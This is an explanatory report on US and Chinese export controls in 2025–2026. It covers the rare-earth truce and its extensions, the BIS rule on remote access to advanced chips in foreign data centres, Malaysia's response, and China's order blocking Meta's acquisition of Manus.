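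Exporters had to determine the buyer's ownership percentages or get a licence, according to Jones Day's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule, China Pauses Rare Earth Export Controls* (2025). The same duty fell on foreign sellers of goods under American controls, so a Korean firm reselling American test equipment would have had to research the shareholders of a buyer in Malaysia.

The number of firms affected is hard to estimate because the rule doesn't list them. If listed companies had an average of five majority-owned subsidiaries that BIS had not already named, the rule would multiply the number of restricted firms by six; with an average of ten, it would multiply it by eleven. These averages are only illustrative, but large industrial groups often have many more subsidiaries. Jones Day expected the rule to affect China most because so many listed companies are there.

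### The deal in Busan

Announcements 61 and 62 were two of six that China issued on 9 October 2025. MOFCOM issued the other four jointly with the customs administration, and they dealt with ordinary exports from China. CGTN's *Chinese commerce ministry suspends some export control measures announced on October 9* (2025) lists superhard materials, lithium batteries and graphite anode materials among the goods they covered. The four announcements also added five rare earths (holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium) to the seven that China had put under licensing in April.

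Donald Trump responded by threatening a 100% tariff on all Chinese goods. Negotiators reached an arrangement in Kuala Lumpur that month, and Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a one-year truce when they met in Busan, South Korea. Under the main terms given in *美中稀土貿易休戰僅延長兩月* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet Sun Media, China would suspend its expanded rare-earth controls and buy large quantities of soybeans and other farm goods, and the United States would cut a tariff linked to fentanyl by ten percentage points. Washington also kept a further 24% tariff suspended, and both sides paused measures against each other's shipping.

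Jones Day fairly describes China's suspension as made in exchange for the suspension of the Affiliates Rule, but the truce had many parts, and the legal texts do not link the two suspensions. MOFCOM's *商务部、海关总署公告2025年第70号* (2025), known as Announcement 70, is a single sentence that suspends all six announcements until 10 November 2026 and gives no reason. MOFCOM did state such a link three days later in its *Decision on Suspending the Implementation of Countermeasures Against Five U.S.-Related Subsidiaries* (2025), which suspended measures against units of the South Korean shipbuilder Hanwha Ocean for a year expressly because the United States had suspended its own shipping measures.

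The American side is no more explicit. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), which renewed the American suspension, mentions neither China nor rare earths. If BIS brought the Affiliates Rule back early, Announcement 61 would therefore stay suspended until MOFCOM issued a new notice, presumably within days.

The United States suspended a rule that had been in force for about six weeks, while most of China's new controls had not yet taken effect. ChemRadar's *Announcement No. 56 of 2025 of the Ministry of Commerce* (2025) records that the controls on rare-earth equipment and related materials were due to begin on 8 November, the day after MOFCOM suspended them. The main parts of Announcement 61 were still more than three weeks from taking effect.

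### Two more months

On 23 September, after talks with the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the truce would be extended from 10 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. ChinaTechNews.com's *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying they had met to see "if we could do a bigger deal". Bessent added that China was buying the 25 million tonnes of soybeans it had promised but was behind on other farm goods. The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026) reports that Beijing welcomed the extension, saying it provided a stable environment for economic cooperation.

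The legal texts came much later. BIS filed its notice on 5 November, four days before its suspension was due to end. MOFCOM extended its own suspension on 9 November, the day before its deadline, through Announcement 58 of 2026. For six weeks, a company planning a shipment in mid-November could rely only on officials' statements.

Some of the other extensions were timed almost to the minute. *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (Ma, 2026) reports that China extended its tariff suspension from 1:01 pm on 10 November, which is one minute past midnight in Washington. The Chinese tariff commission also noted that Washington planned to replace emergency tariffs, which the commission said had been ruled invalid, with tariffs under a different American law. It warned that China would adjust its own countermeasures as appropriate. The tariff half of the bargain could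 therefore change even if neither government changed its export controls.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour, but did not change the date. EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) reports no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology, and BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the two leaders agreed only to maintain the existing truce. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes the work of the new Board of Trade as barely under way. The board had held its first meeting, by video, on 13 November, and its agriculture working group had yet to meet.

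On 1 December, Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) still gave 10 January as the deadline. The two leaders are expected to meet once more before then, at the December G20 summit in Miami.

### What neither side suspended

| Measure | Government | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliates Rule | United States | Suspended to 10 January 2027 |
| The six announcements of 9 October 2025 | China | Suspended to 10 January 2027 |
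| Ban on dual-use exports to 16 American entities | China | Suspended for two months from 10 November; exporters need licences |
| Metals clause of Announcement 46 | China | Suspended to 27 January 2027 |
| Military clause of Announcement 46 | China | In force |
| Military bans and listings against Japan | China | In force |
| Licensing of seven rare earths, April 2025 | China | In force |
| Restrictions on companies BIS has listed by name | United States | In force |

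Some of the suspended measures still leave a good deal of control in place. In April 2025, China banned dual-use exports to 16 American entities. The suspension replaced that ban with a licensing requirement. According to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026), exporters may now apply to supply the entities, and MOFCOM grants licences to applications that meet its requirements.

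The April 2025 licensing regime matters most for supply. It covers the same seven metals as Announcement 61, plus certain magnets made from them. It is an ordinary border control that covers exports to every destination. A Chinese exporter must apply to MOFCOM for a license and name the foreign customer, and MOFCOM decides each case separately.

American imports of Chinese rare earths fell steeply and did not recover during the truce. Sun Media's *美中稀土停火協議展延兩個月* (2026) reports that the United States imported an average of 19.3 tonnes a month of rare-earth compounds and metals from China in the eleven months after the Busan deal, down 75% from 76.8 tonnes before. The tonnages are small, presumably because the count covers only the controlled elements.

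Chinese magnet exports to the United States held up better. In the first half of 2026 they were about 20% below their 2022–2024 average, according to Colliander's *Trots avtal* (2026). MiningMX's *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit* (2026) puts them at 512 tonnes in August, down 13% from a year earlier and 20% from July.

Raw material exports fell much further than magnet exports, perhaps because MOFCOM is more willing to approve finished magnets than the metals a foreign competitor would need to make its own. That would fit China's industrial interests, but the totals can't prove it. The magnet figures also include neodymium magnets that contain no dysprosium or terbium and need no licence under the April rules, so exports of the controlled kinds may have fallen by much more than 20%.

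Import figures also do not show how many applications MOFCOM refused, since some American buyers may have stopped applying, found another supplier or cut their orders because of tariffs. But Newsroom America's *CSIS* (2026), which summarises an analysis by Gracelin Baskaran and Max Martin of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that China's "selective" controls hit the United States and Japan hardest. Buyers in every country depend on the same licensing system, so this difference suggests MOFCOM is using its discretion against particular countries.

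Sun Media also cites an estimate that full enforcement of China's rare-earth restrictions would put nearly $6.5 trillion a year of manufacturing outside China at risk. This is best read as a measure of exposure. Such a total includes the full value of a $40,000 car that depends on a few dollars' worth of dysprosium, even if the factory would find another magnet within a month.

The truce therefore did little for an American company that buys dysprosium directly from China. Its supplier needed a licence from MOFCOM before October 2025 and still needs one. The truce instead helped manufacturers outside China, such as a Thai motor factory or a Japanese magnet maker, that would otherwise have needed Beijing's permission to sell to a customer in a third country.

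### Retaliation or a plan

One common interpretation of the October rules is that China was retaliating against the Affiliates Rule. Another is that officials had been building these controls for years and the Affiliates Rule gave them a good moment to announce them. Which interpretation is right affects what Washington could gain by repealing its own rule. Repeal might end the matter if China was retaliating, but if China wanted the system anyway, repeal would remove one grievance and perhaps gain Washington some time.

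The timing supports the view that China's rules were retaliation. MOFCOM complained publicly about the Affiliates Rule within days, then acted ten days after BIS and copied the 50% figure. It later suspended its rules in the same week as the Americans and renewed the suspension to the same date.

But the timing is also a problem for this reading. China made the six announcements on the first working day after its National Day holiday, which ran from 1 to 8 October in 2025, so officials had almost no normal working time after the American rule appeared. They could have added the 50% clause over the holiday, but they could hardly have written six sets of controls and agreed four of them with the customs administration.

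ChemRadar's *China Temporarily Suspends Export Controls on Key Raw Materials Including Rare Earths* (2025) traces the legal basis for the announcements to the Export Control Law and the Foreign Trade Law. Article 49 of the dual-use regulation gave Beijing the power to regulate sales between foreign countries. Premier Li Qiang signed that regulation a year before BIS issued the Affiliates Rule. If the South Korean press reports are right, Beijing was already warning Korean manufacturers in the spring of 2025 about Chinese rare earths in their exports.

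Officials' statements are less helpful because they suggest both security and retaliation as motives. MOFCOM described the rules as non-proliferation measures aimed at no particular country, but it also listed recent American restrictions as grievances. The suspension makes the non-proliferation explanation harder to accept. Announcement 61 told officials to refuse licences for foreign military users in principle, and MOFCOM suspended that policy with the rest of the announcement. If the danger was Chinese dysprosium in foreign missiles, concessions on soybeans and port fees did nothing to reduce it. The military clause of Announcement 46, which MOFCOM never suspended, looks much more like a security measure.

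The same objection applies to the United States. BIS bases the Affiliates Rule on its power to restrict foreign companies that threaten national security, but in its notice extending the suspension, it does not claim that any such threat has receded.

The dates support the second reading for most of the package, but the first for its timing and the 50% clause. China may also have wanted something to trade, since most of the controls were due to start after Trump and Xi had met and could easily be withdrawn before then. That is limited evidence, because companies need notice of a complicated rule and a delayed start is normal. China's actions during the truce are stronger evidence. In 2026, while the Affiliates Rule remained suspended, it banned foreigners from passing Chinese goods to Japan's military and put 40 Japanese names on its restricted-party list. Repealing the American rule would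 probably not persuade Beijing to give up this kind of control.

### Suspended rules come back by default

Unlike a repealed rule, a suspended one returns on a set date unless officials act to stop it. AlterNet's *Trump races to stop November 10 time bomb* (2026) describes the end of the truce as an "automatic snapback" of Chinese controls.

The legal difference between suspending a rule and repealing it is smaller than it sounds. BIS can issue export control rules without first asking for public comment, and MOFCOM needed only one sentence to suspend six announcements, so either could replace a repealed rule in a few days. The main difference is that a failed summit or a missed deadline is enough to bring back suspended rules, while someone would have to decide to reimpose repealed ones and take the blame.

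BIS has suspended the Affiliates Rule without repealing it, and has kept the public comments on it for "future, subsequent rulemakings". The suspension runs "through" 10 January in the extension notice's summary but "until" 10 January in its line on dates, so it is unclear whether the rule returns on the 11th or the 10th. An exporter shipping to a listed company's subsidiary would be safer sending the goods by the 9th.

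The consequences of letting the suspension expire are harsher for Announcement 61. Its main clauses were due to start on 1 December 2025, and Announcement 70 did not set a new start date. If the suspension ends without further action, those clauses should apply at once, without the seven weeks' notice that companies had in 2025. A magnet maker in Japan might then need a Chinese licence to export magnets it had made during the truce, and its customers would have no declarations showing how much Chinese material the goods contained.

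Stockpiling during the suspension helps only if the stock is in the country where it will be used. Sales within one country need no licence, so an American factory could still buy Chinese terbium from a warehouse in Ohio if the rule returned. The owner of terbium stored in Rotterdam would need MOFCOM's permission to ship it to the United States, even if they had bought it while the rule was suspended.

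Companies also had reason to keep checking who owned their customers. Jones Day pointed out that BIS could still add affiliates to its lists by name during the suspension, and advised companies to maintain strong compliance programmes. An exporter that already knew which buyers belonged to listed groups could react quickly if BIS did so, and updating existing ownership research costs fairly little.

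The mining analyst Chris Berry, cited by Sun Media, says Western countries are building an alternative rare-earth supply chain almost from nothing and that the United States cannot prepare for a cut-off by the truce's deadlines. Zoe Oysul of SAFE, an American non-profit, warned manufacturers not to slow their search for other suppliers just because relations had temporarily improved. Baskaran counts more than 40 US critical-mineral agreements signed under the second Trump administration, most of them not legally binding. A separation plant takes years to build, but since November companies deciding whether to pay for one have known China's rules only two months ahead.

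## Claims over AI firms and data centres abroad in 2026

The truce covered only particular rules, so both governments could still make new claims over companies abroad. In April 2026 China ordered the reversal of the American company Meta's takeover of Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore. In November the United States began requiring licences for data centres abroad to rent large amounts of American computing power to Chinese companies.

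### Renting chips instead of buying them

A company can train an AI model by renting chips in a data centre in another country and using them over the internet, which is known as remote access. For years, American export controls did not restrict this. In January 2009 BIS concluded that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud, and it reaffirmed that position in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS likewise did not treat a foreigner's use of a program on an American server as an export, provided that the foreigner could not download the program and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

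BIS was stricter about selling advanced chips than about renting them out. Since November 2023 it has required a licence for sales of these chips to companies headquartered in China, including their subsidiaries elsewhere. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026) explains that BIS repeated this in guidance of 31 May 2026 because its decision to drop the AI Diffusion Rule had left some doubt. A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary therefore could not buy a thousand advanced chips unless the seller had a licence, but it could rent the same number from a local data centre.

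The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed a rule to close this gap, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. It requires a licence to export or reexport advanced chips, or transfer them within a foreign country, if the party doing so knows that a data centre will use them to provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. China is under such an embargo. BIS reviews applications case by case.

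Under the rule, BIS still controls the chips, and the identity of the data centre's customer triggers the licence requirement. Wiley accordingly finds that the rule narrows but does not entirely overturn the old position on cloud computing. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of an article by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, is slightly inexact in law when it describes the rule as treating remote access as an export.

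This approach works because American jurisdiction follows a chip abroad and a change of use counts as a transfer, so a chip can need a new licence even if it hasn't moved. Morrison Foerster point out that this applies even if the company now holding the chip had no part in the original sale. Putting the chip into a foreign-made server does not exempt it either, since the rule has no de minimis level.

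BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". That fairly describes its purpose, since a Chinese company can train the same model on rented chips as on its own. But the control gives data centre operators a continuing duty. They used to have to consider American rules mainly when they bought or sold chips, and now they also have to consider them when they sign up a customer.

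### How much computing power is significant

The threshold is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). TPP measures a chip's speed, adjusted for the length of the numbers it works with:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of each number in bits

A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 16,000, which is close to that of Nvidia's H200. A data centre reaches the threshold with 750 such chips:

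12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750

The faster the chips, the fewer it takes to exceed the remote-access threshold. The January 2026 change on direct chip sales to China covers chips below 21,000 TPP each, according to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (2026). It would take 572 chips just below that limit to exceed the threshold. Developers train the largest models on tens of thousands of chips, so the remote-access rule also covers much smaller projects.

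BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", even when the links are purely digital, so an operator cannot stay below the threshold by splitting one large service between buildings. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

It is less clear whether an operator has to add up the computing power used by different customers. BIS's introduction to the rule refers to computing power for "an entity" headquartered in one of the listed places, which could mean that each customer has its own allowance. Morrison Foerster describe an aggregate limit on access by "companies" from those places, and suggest that operators with several sites consider separating the computing that serves those companies from the rest. If two unrelated Chinese companies rent 400 H200s each, each is far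 below the threshold but their total exceeds it, so a careful operator would add them together.

A Chinese company could also rent 700 chips from each of ten unconnected data centres, for a total of 7,000, without any one operator exceeding the threshold. This would be a poor way to train a large model, because the chips must constantly exchange results over very fast connections, and connecting the sites might make them "linked". It would work better for inference (running a finished model to answer users' requests), since each site can handle its own requests. That may be one reason SemiAnalysis expects Chinese labs to train in China and run models overseas, although the rule covers both uses above the threshold.

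BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as software that suggests products in an online shop or posts on social media, because it believes they do not pose the same threat to national security as advanced AI models. The same chips can often run either, so an operator that relies on this exemption needs to know both who its customer is and what the customer is running.

### A Malaysian data centre with a Chinese customer

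Suppose a Malaysian company owns a data centre in Johor with 2,000 chips, each with a total processing performance (TPP) of 16,000. One customer is a Singapore company with a Singapore address, Singapore directors and perhaps no Chinese staff. Under the rule, none of those details about the customer matter, because its ultimate parent is in Hangzhou, China.

| What the customer rents after 19 November 2026 | Total TPP | American licence needed for remote access? |
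|---|---|---|
| 500 chips | 8,000,000 | No |
| 750 chips | 12,000,000 | No, because the total must exceed the threshold |
| 800 chips | 12,800,000 | Yes |
| 500 chips in Johor and 300 at a linked site in Thailand | 12,800,000 | Yes |
| 800 chips, used only for an online shop's recommendations | 12,800,000 | No |

If the operator plans to rent out 800 chips when it orders them, the seller needs a licence before shipping. The American regulations count awareness of a high probability as knowledge, so the seller cannot protect itself by not asking. If the operator bought the chips for a Malaysian bank and later offers them to the Hangzhou group's subsidiary, the operator or another party making the transfer must get the licence.

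BIS requires data centres and chip exporters to investigate any direct or indirect ownership or control of their customers by people in the listed places. This duty is broader than the licensing test. If a Chinese investor held 30% of a genuine Singapore company, the stake alone would not give the company a Chinese parent, but a data centre operator serving it would still have to investigate the stake. Unlike the suspended Affiliates Rule, the licensing test has no fixed percentage and does not depend on whether BIS has put the parent on a restricted-party list.

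The operator has slightly more time if it was already providing this service. If the customer had been renting 800 chips since the summer, the operator has 90 days from the rule's effective date to get a licence, reduce the rental to 750 chips or fewer, or end it. AIAIAI.FYI gives the deadline as 17 February 2027. But if the customer had 500 chips in the summer and wants 300 more in December, the operator appears to need a licence first, because it was not providing a significant volume of computing power when the rule came out.

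An operator that ignores the deadline will "face future export restrictions". This is an odd penalty for a licensing rule because it could restrict the operator's future purchases without clearly making its current service illegal. BIS may have chosen it because an operator that merely continues its service is not obviously transferring anything. However, Morrison Foerster notes that BIS also makes "contestable" claims about the legal status of earlier data centres that gave Chinese companies remote access, so operators may disagree with BIS about whether they were ever free to provide the service.

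The threat of losing access to new American chips should still be effective, because a data centre that cannot buy them falls behind its competitors within a few years, and most of its customers are free to move. The threat would matter less to an operator that planned to use its present chips until they wore out, or to one that could switch to Chinese chips.

### Chips for five countries

The rule's second main part now requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if no Chinese company will use them. BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal in these countries. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

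This part requires no licence for chips going to a company that is headquartered in the United States or has its ultimate parent there, as long as the exporter meets certain reporting conditions. An exporter would therefore need an American licence to send the Malaysian operator in Johor another 1,000 chips to serve a Japanese bank, but could send the same chips to a nearby American cloud company serving the same bank without one.

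The exception for American companies does not cover remote access. If the American company rents 800 of its chips to the Hangzhou group's subsidiary, it needs a licence for that service, just as its Malaysian competitor does. For a data centre in Johor, the remote-access part of the rule therefore depends on who its customers' parent companies are, while the other part depends on who its own parent is.

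Shipments already in transit on 19 November have a 30-day grace period if they meet certain conditions. AIAIAI.FYI gives 21 December as the last day for them to arrive.

BIS also tightened its January 2025 checks on companies that manufacture or package advanced chips designed by others. These companies now have fewer ways to show that a chip is not a restricted data-centre chip if the designer, or in some cases its ultimate parent, is in a place where AI chips require a licence. BIS wants to stop companies from certain countries from using manufacturers in third countries to get chips they could not buy from American suppliers.

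In the rule, BIS also warns governments that it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion", and might respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status under American export controls. It might also put foreign companies involved in evasion on the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them. Import restrictions would be unusually broad, because they could hurt businesses with no connection to a country's data centres, such as its furniture makers.

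### Who wrote the rule

The Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's forum for security policy, wrote the rule and directed the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to issue it, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

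Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had negotiated the extension of the truce with China two months earlier, and his department helped to write the rule. The administration therefore presumably considered the rule compatible with the truce, or thought it worth the risk. Without the Treasury's involvement, one could have read the rule as the work of export control officials who disliked the truce or had not thought about its effect on the talks.

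The rule also pleased members of Congress who wanted tighter controls. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the rule closed loopholes China had exploited for years.

### China's replies of 17 November

MOFCOM responded the day after BIS filed the rule. Its spokesperson accused the United States of abusing export controls, stretching the idea of national security and interfering in normal business between Chinese and foreign companies. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) also quotes a threat of countermeasures if Washington "insist[s] on going its own way". Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the restrictions "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" the same day,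 according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). "Long-arm jurisdiction" is the usual Chinese term for American laws that apply abroad.

The accusation of abuse may have a legal purpose, since Article 48 of the 2020 Export Control Law allows countermeasures against such abuse. MOFCOM did not cite the article, but its statement contains most of what the ministry would need to invoke it.

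The objection to long-arm jurisdiction is harder to take at face value, because China was then forbidding companies anywhere in the world to pass its dual-use goods to Japan's military and had only suspended its own licensing of rare-earth sales between foreign countries. The complaint about business with third countries has more substance, since a Malaysian data centre and a Chinese customer may now need Washington's permission for a service that both their governments allow.

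MOFCOM made its threat conditional and was fairly restrained over the following week. Trump and Xi kept the truce when they met on the day the rule took effect. Five days later, MOFCOM extended the suspension of its metals ban, though it could have let the suspension lapse in retaliation. Perhaps China did not want to lose the rest of the truce over this rule, or was waiting to see how many licences BIS would grant before the February deadline.

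### Malaysia's response

Malaysia's data centres have attracted nearly $100 billion of investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Mustaffa (2026), in *'Sudden chill amid a boom'*, puts investment in data centres and cloud computing at 123.5 billion ringgit in the first nine months of 2026. Mustaffa sees the greatest risk for projects that rely on demand from Chinese AI companies.

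Malaysia's government initially responded by cooperating. Trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani said on 18 November that data centre operators should comply with the American restrictions, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that he wanted Washington to explain the licensing requirements and how they applied to services for third parties. Malaysia was also investigating allegations that companies had re-exported chips.

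Johari planned to notify 117 approved data centre projects of the requirements, but only after Washington had officially communicated them to Malaysia, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). The operators could not safely wait for that notice, because the rule took effect the day after Johari spoke and applies to them whether or not their government has told them about it.

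By 1 December Malaysia's position had hardened somewhat. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted the rule for American companies but rejected limits on investors from other countries, according to *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (The Straits Times, 2026).

The rule does almost the opposite. Under its second part, American companies can still bring chips into Malaysia without a licence, while Malaysian, Japanese and Chinese investors need one. Anwar therefore accepted the rule for American companies, which it restricts least, and objected to it for the investors it restricts most. His objection does not help these investors in practice, because Malaysia cannot issue an American licence and their suppliers will not ship the chips without one. Malaysia could refuse to help enforce the rule, but BIS might then accuse it of tolerating evasion.

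Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil face the same choice if they want to host more data centres. They can lobby for licences on behalf of their own companies, or rely more on American cloud providers, which can keep building. Relying on American providers is easier, and it would leave more of each country's computing capacity controlled by companies that the United States can regulate directly.

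Companies reacted before most of these questions were answered. SemiAnalysis reports that Nvidia told its partners to halt shipments of AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries and that banks put related loans on hold. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule. The figure comes from one research firm, covers little more than two weeks, and combines cancelled deals with deals that may go ahead once BIS grants a licence. It still suggests that the rule affected business well before anyone had missed a deadline.

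SemiAnalysis also estimates that restricted Nvidia chips with a total power demand of more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China itself. Limits on remote access do not affect these chips. The licence requirement for the five countries might help, since it lets BIS examine a buyer before the chips leave the supplier.

### Manus moves to Singapore

China's best-known claim over an AI company abroad had started almost a year earlier. Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as research or building a website with little supervision. Butterfly Effect, a start-up with offices in Beijing and Wuhan, launched it in March 2025. It relied partly on other companies' language models, including Anthropic's Claude and versions of Alibaba's Qwen. Butterfly Effect's engineers wrote the software that coordinated these models.

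Manus soon attracted the attention of both the American and Chinese governments. Benchmark, an American venture capital firm, led a $75 million investment in the company in spring 2025, and the news site Semafor reported that the US Treasury was asking whether the deal fell under American limits on investing in Chinese AI. That summer Manus moved its headquarters to Singapore, relocated some engineers and laid off most of its staff in China.

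Meta announced at the end of December that it was buying Manus, for more than $2 billion according to the Wall Street Journal. To reassure Americans, Meta said that Manus would have no Chinese owners after the deal and would stop operating in China. From Beijing's point of view, a successful Chinese start-up had moved its people and technology abroad within a year and then sold itself to an American competitor.

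### What MOFCOM said it would examine

MOFCOM spokesman He Yadong announced on 8 January 2026 that the ministry would work with other departments to review whether the acquisition complied with Chinese laws on export controls, technology imports and exports, and overseas investment. Each set of laws could apply to a different part of what Manus had done.

China's 2020 Export Control Law covers technology that Chinese citizens provide to foreigners, and Article 2 is usually read to include transfers made abroad. If Manus's software were a controlled item, a Chinese engineer in Singapore might need MOFCOM's permission to explain it to a colleague at Meta. But an agent that organises web research is not an obvious dual-use item.

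The rules on technology exports were a better fit. They rest on a separate catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. China had already used this catalogue in the dispute over TikTok. In August 2020, while Trump was pressing the Chinese company ByteDance to sell the app's American business, MOFCOM and the science ministry added technology for personalised recommendations and some technology for interacting with computers, such as speech recognition. The United States, by contrast, now considers commercial recommender systems harmless enough to exempt from its remote-access rule.

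To use the catalogue against Manus, officials would have had to find a listed technology in its product and decide when the export took place. If the engineers took the technology with them in the summer of 2025, any violation happened months before Meta made its offer, and blocking the sale would not undo it. If they wrote the valuable parts in Singapore, it is doubtful that anything left China. Manus's reliance on Claude and Qwen complicates the case further, because some of what made the product useful came from an American company and some from software that Alibaba had already released to the public.

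The overseas investment rules cover Chinese companies and individuals that set up or buy businesses abroad. They could apply to how Manus's owners arranged its move to Singapore, but they contain little on who may buy the company afterwards.

### An order under investment law

The review moved away from MOFCOM. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main economic planning agency, had called chief executive Xiao Hong and chief scientist Ji Yichao to a meeting in Beijing. Officials then told the two founders they could travel within China but could not leave the country while the review continued.

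On 27 April the NDRC's office for security reviews of foreign investment prohibited the foreign acquisition of Manus and told the parties to withdraw the transaction. The final order therefore did not rest on export control law or the technology catalogue, although MOFCOM had named export control law first in January. Meta maintained that the deal had complied fully with the applicable law.

China's investment review rules took effect in January 2021. They cover foreign investments that affect national security, including indirect investments and purchases of Chinese companies. The NDRC and MOFCOM jointly lead the reviews. An investor that has already carried out a prohibited deal must dispose of the shares or assets within a set period and restore the situation that existed before the deal. Under China's Foreign Investment Law, a review decision is final, so Meta could not expect a Chinese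 court to overturn it.

These rules apply to foreign investment in China, but Meta was buying a company headquartered in Singapore. The NDRC must have considered Manus Chinese enough for the purchase to count as foreign investment in China. It could have relied on the businesses that Manus's owners had set up in Beijing and Wuhan, or treated the move to Singapore as a step towards a foreign takeover of what was still a Chinese company. Its published decision is a single sentence and gives no reason.

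The Manus decision is a poor guide for other founders. A company can check whether its technology is in MOFCOM's catalogue before it moves, but it cannot tell from the decision how many years it would have to spend abroad, or how much of its software it would have to rewrite there, before Beijing no longer claimed authority over a sale.

Using investment law made the order easier to write. Officials had to find a threat to national security, which they could do without explaining it in public. Export control or technology export law would have required them to identify a controlled technology and a transfer without a licence.

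Carrying out the order is more difficult. Meta can return the shares and the sellers the money, but its engineers may already have studied Manus's code and worked with the people who wrote it. An outsider can check who owns Manus afterwards, but not what Meta has learned from it. China could put pressure on the parties mainly because the two founders were in the country. If the founders had stayed in Singapore, officials could still have acted against their interests and the company's remaining businesses in China, but would have had much less influence over a sale between two foreign companies.

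The Chinese AI industry had faced some travel restrictions before. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly because they feared the travellers might reveal confidential information. The authorities can give such instructions without a list of controlled technology, but the instructions work only on people who are in China or expect to return. An engineer who sees them as a sign of further restrictions therefore has a reason to leave early.

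### Chips and headquarters, people and origins

| | American remote-access rule | Chinese order on Manus |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Export control | Security review of foreign investment |
| Connection to the regulating state | Chips under American export controls | Apparently the company's Chinese origins |
| Foreign party that causes concern | A customer with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China | A foreign buyer |
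| Form | A general rule with a numerical threshold | A decision about one company |
| Main source of pressure | Access to future American chips | People and businesses in China |

The connection listed for China is partly a guess, because the NDRC gave no reasons. MOFCOM's January statement, which refers to technology exports and overseas investment, is the best evidence that officials were concerned about where the technology and the people had come from.

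A company can do more about its reliance on American technology than about its Chinese origins. The Malaysian data centre can rent fewer chips to its Chinese customer, find a customer from another country or, in time, buy chips that are free of American technology. Manus had no comparable way to shed its origins. China blocked its sale even though it had changed its headquarters and most of its staff.

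The two approaches would also classify Manus differently. If it had remained independent in Singapore, it could have rented 800 H200s from the data centre in Johor without an American licence, despite its Chinese founders, provided BIS accepted that its headquarters had really moved and that it had no parent in China. Under Meta's ownership its ultimate parent would have been American, so it could even have imported its own chips into Malaysia without a licence, subject to the reporting conditions. Moving to Singapore was a fairly effective way to deal with American controls, but it also brought the company into conflict with Beijing.

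## What the Chinese rules share with the American ones and where they differ

China's export controls cover foreign trade on the same four grounds as the American rules: where goods originated, how much controlled content they contain, what technology was used to make them, and who owns the buyer. Geopolitechs matches each of the three classes of goods in Announcement 61 to a paragraph of the American regulations. The two systems differ mainly in the range of goods they cover and in how officials apply the rules.

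| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | All US-origin items, wherever they are | Chinese-origin dual-use items bound for American or Japanese military users, or for some listed companies |
| Content share | Above 25%, above 10% or any amount, depending on the item and destination | 0.1% or more, for certain rare-earth products (suspended) |
| Technology used | Specified American technology, software or plant equipment | Chinese rare-earth technology (suspended) |
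| Ownership | Firms at least 50% owned by listed companies (suspended); the ultimate parent under some chip rules | Firms at least 50% owned by listed companies, for rare-earth goods only (suspended) |
| Range of items | Over 3,000 listed items, plus unlisted goods for some buyers | About 900 listed items; 13 materials and certain products under Announcement 61 |
| Licence policy | Varies by item, destination, buyer and use | Refusal for military and listed users, case-by-case review for advanced chips, promised approval for other civilian uses |
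| Published guidance | Long regulations with definitions, an online decision tool, enquiries by phone and email | Short notices, a guide for applicants, enquiries by email and website |
| Appeal against a refused licence | To the head of BIS | Administrative reconsideration, which is final |
| Fines for foreigners | Up to twice the value of the deal or about $374,000 per violation, whichever is higher | No stated amount |
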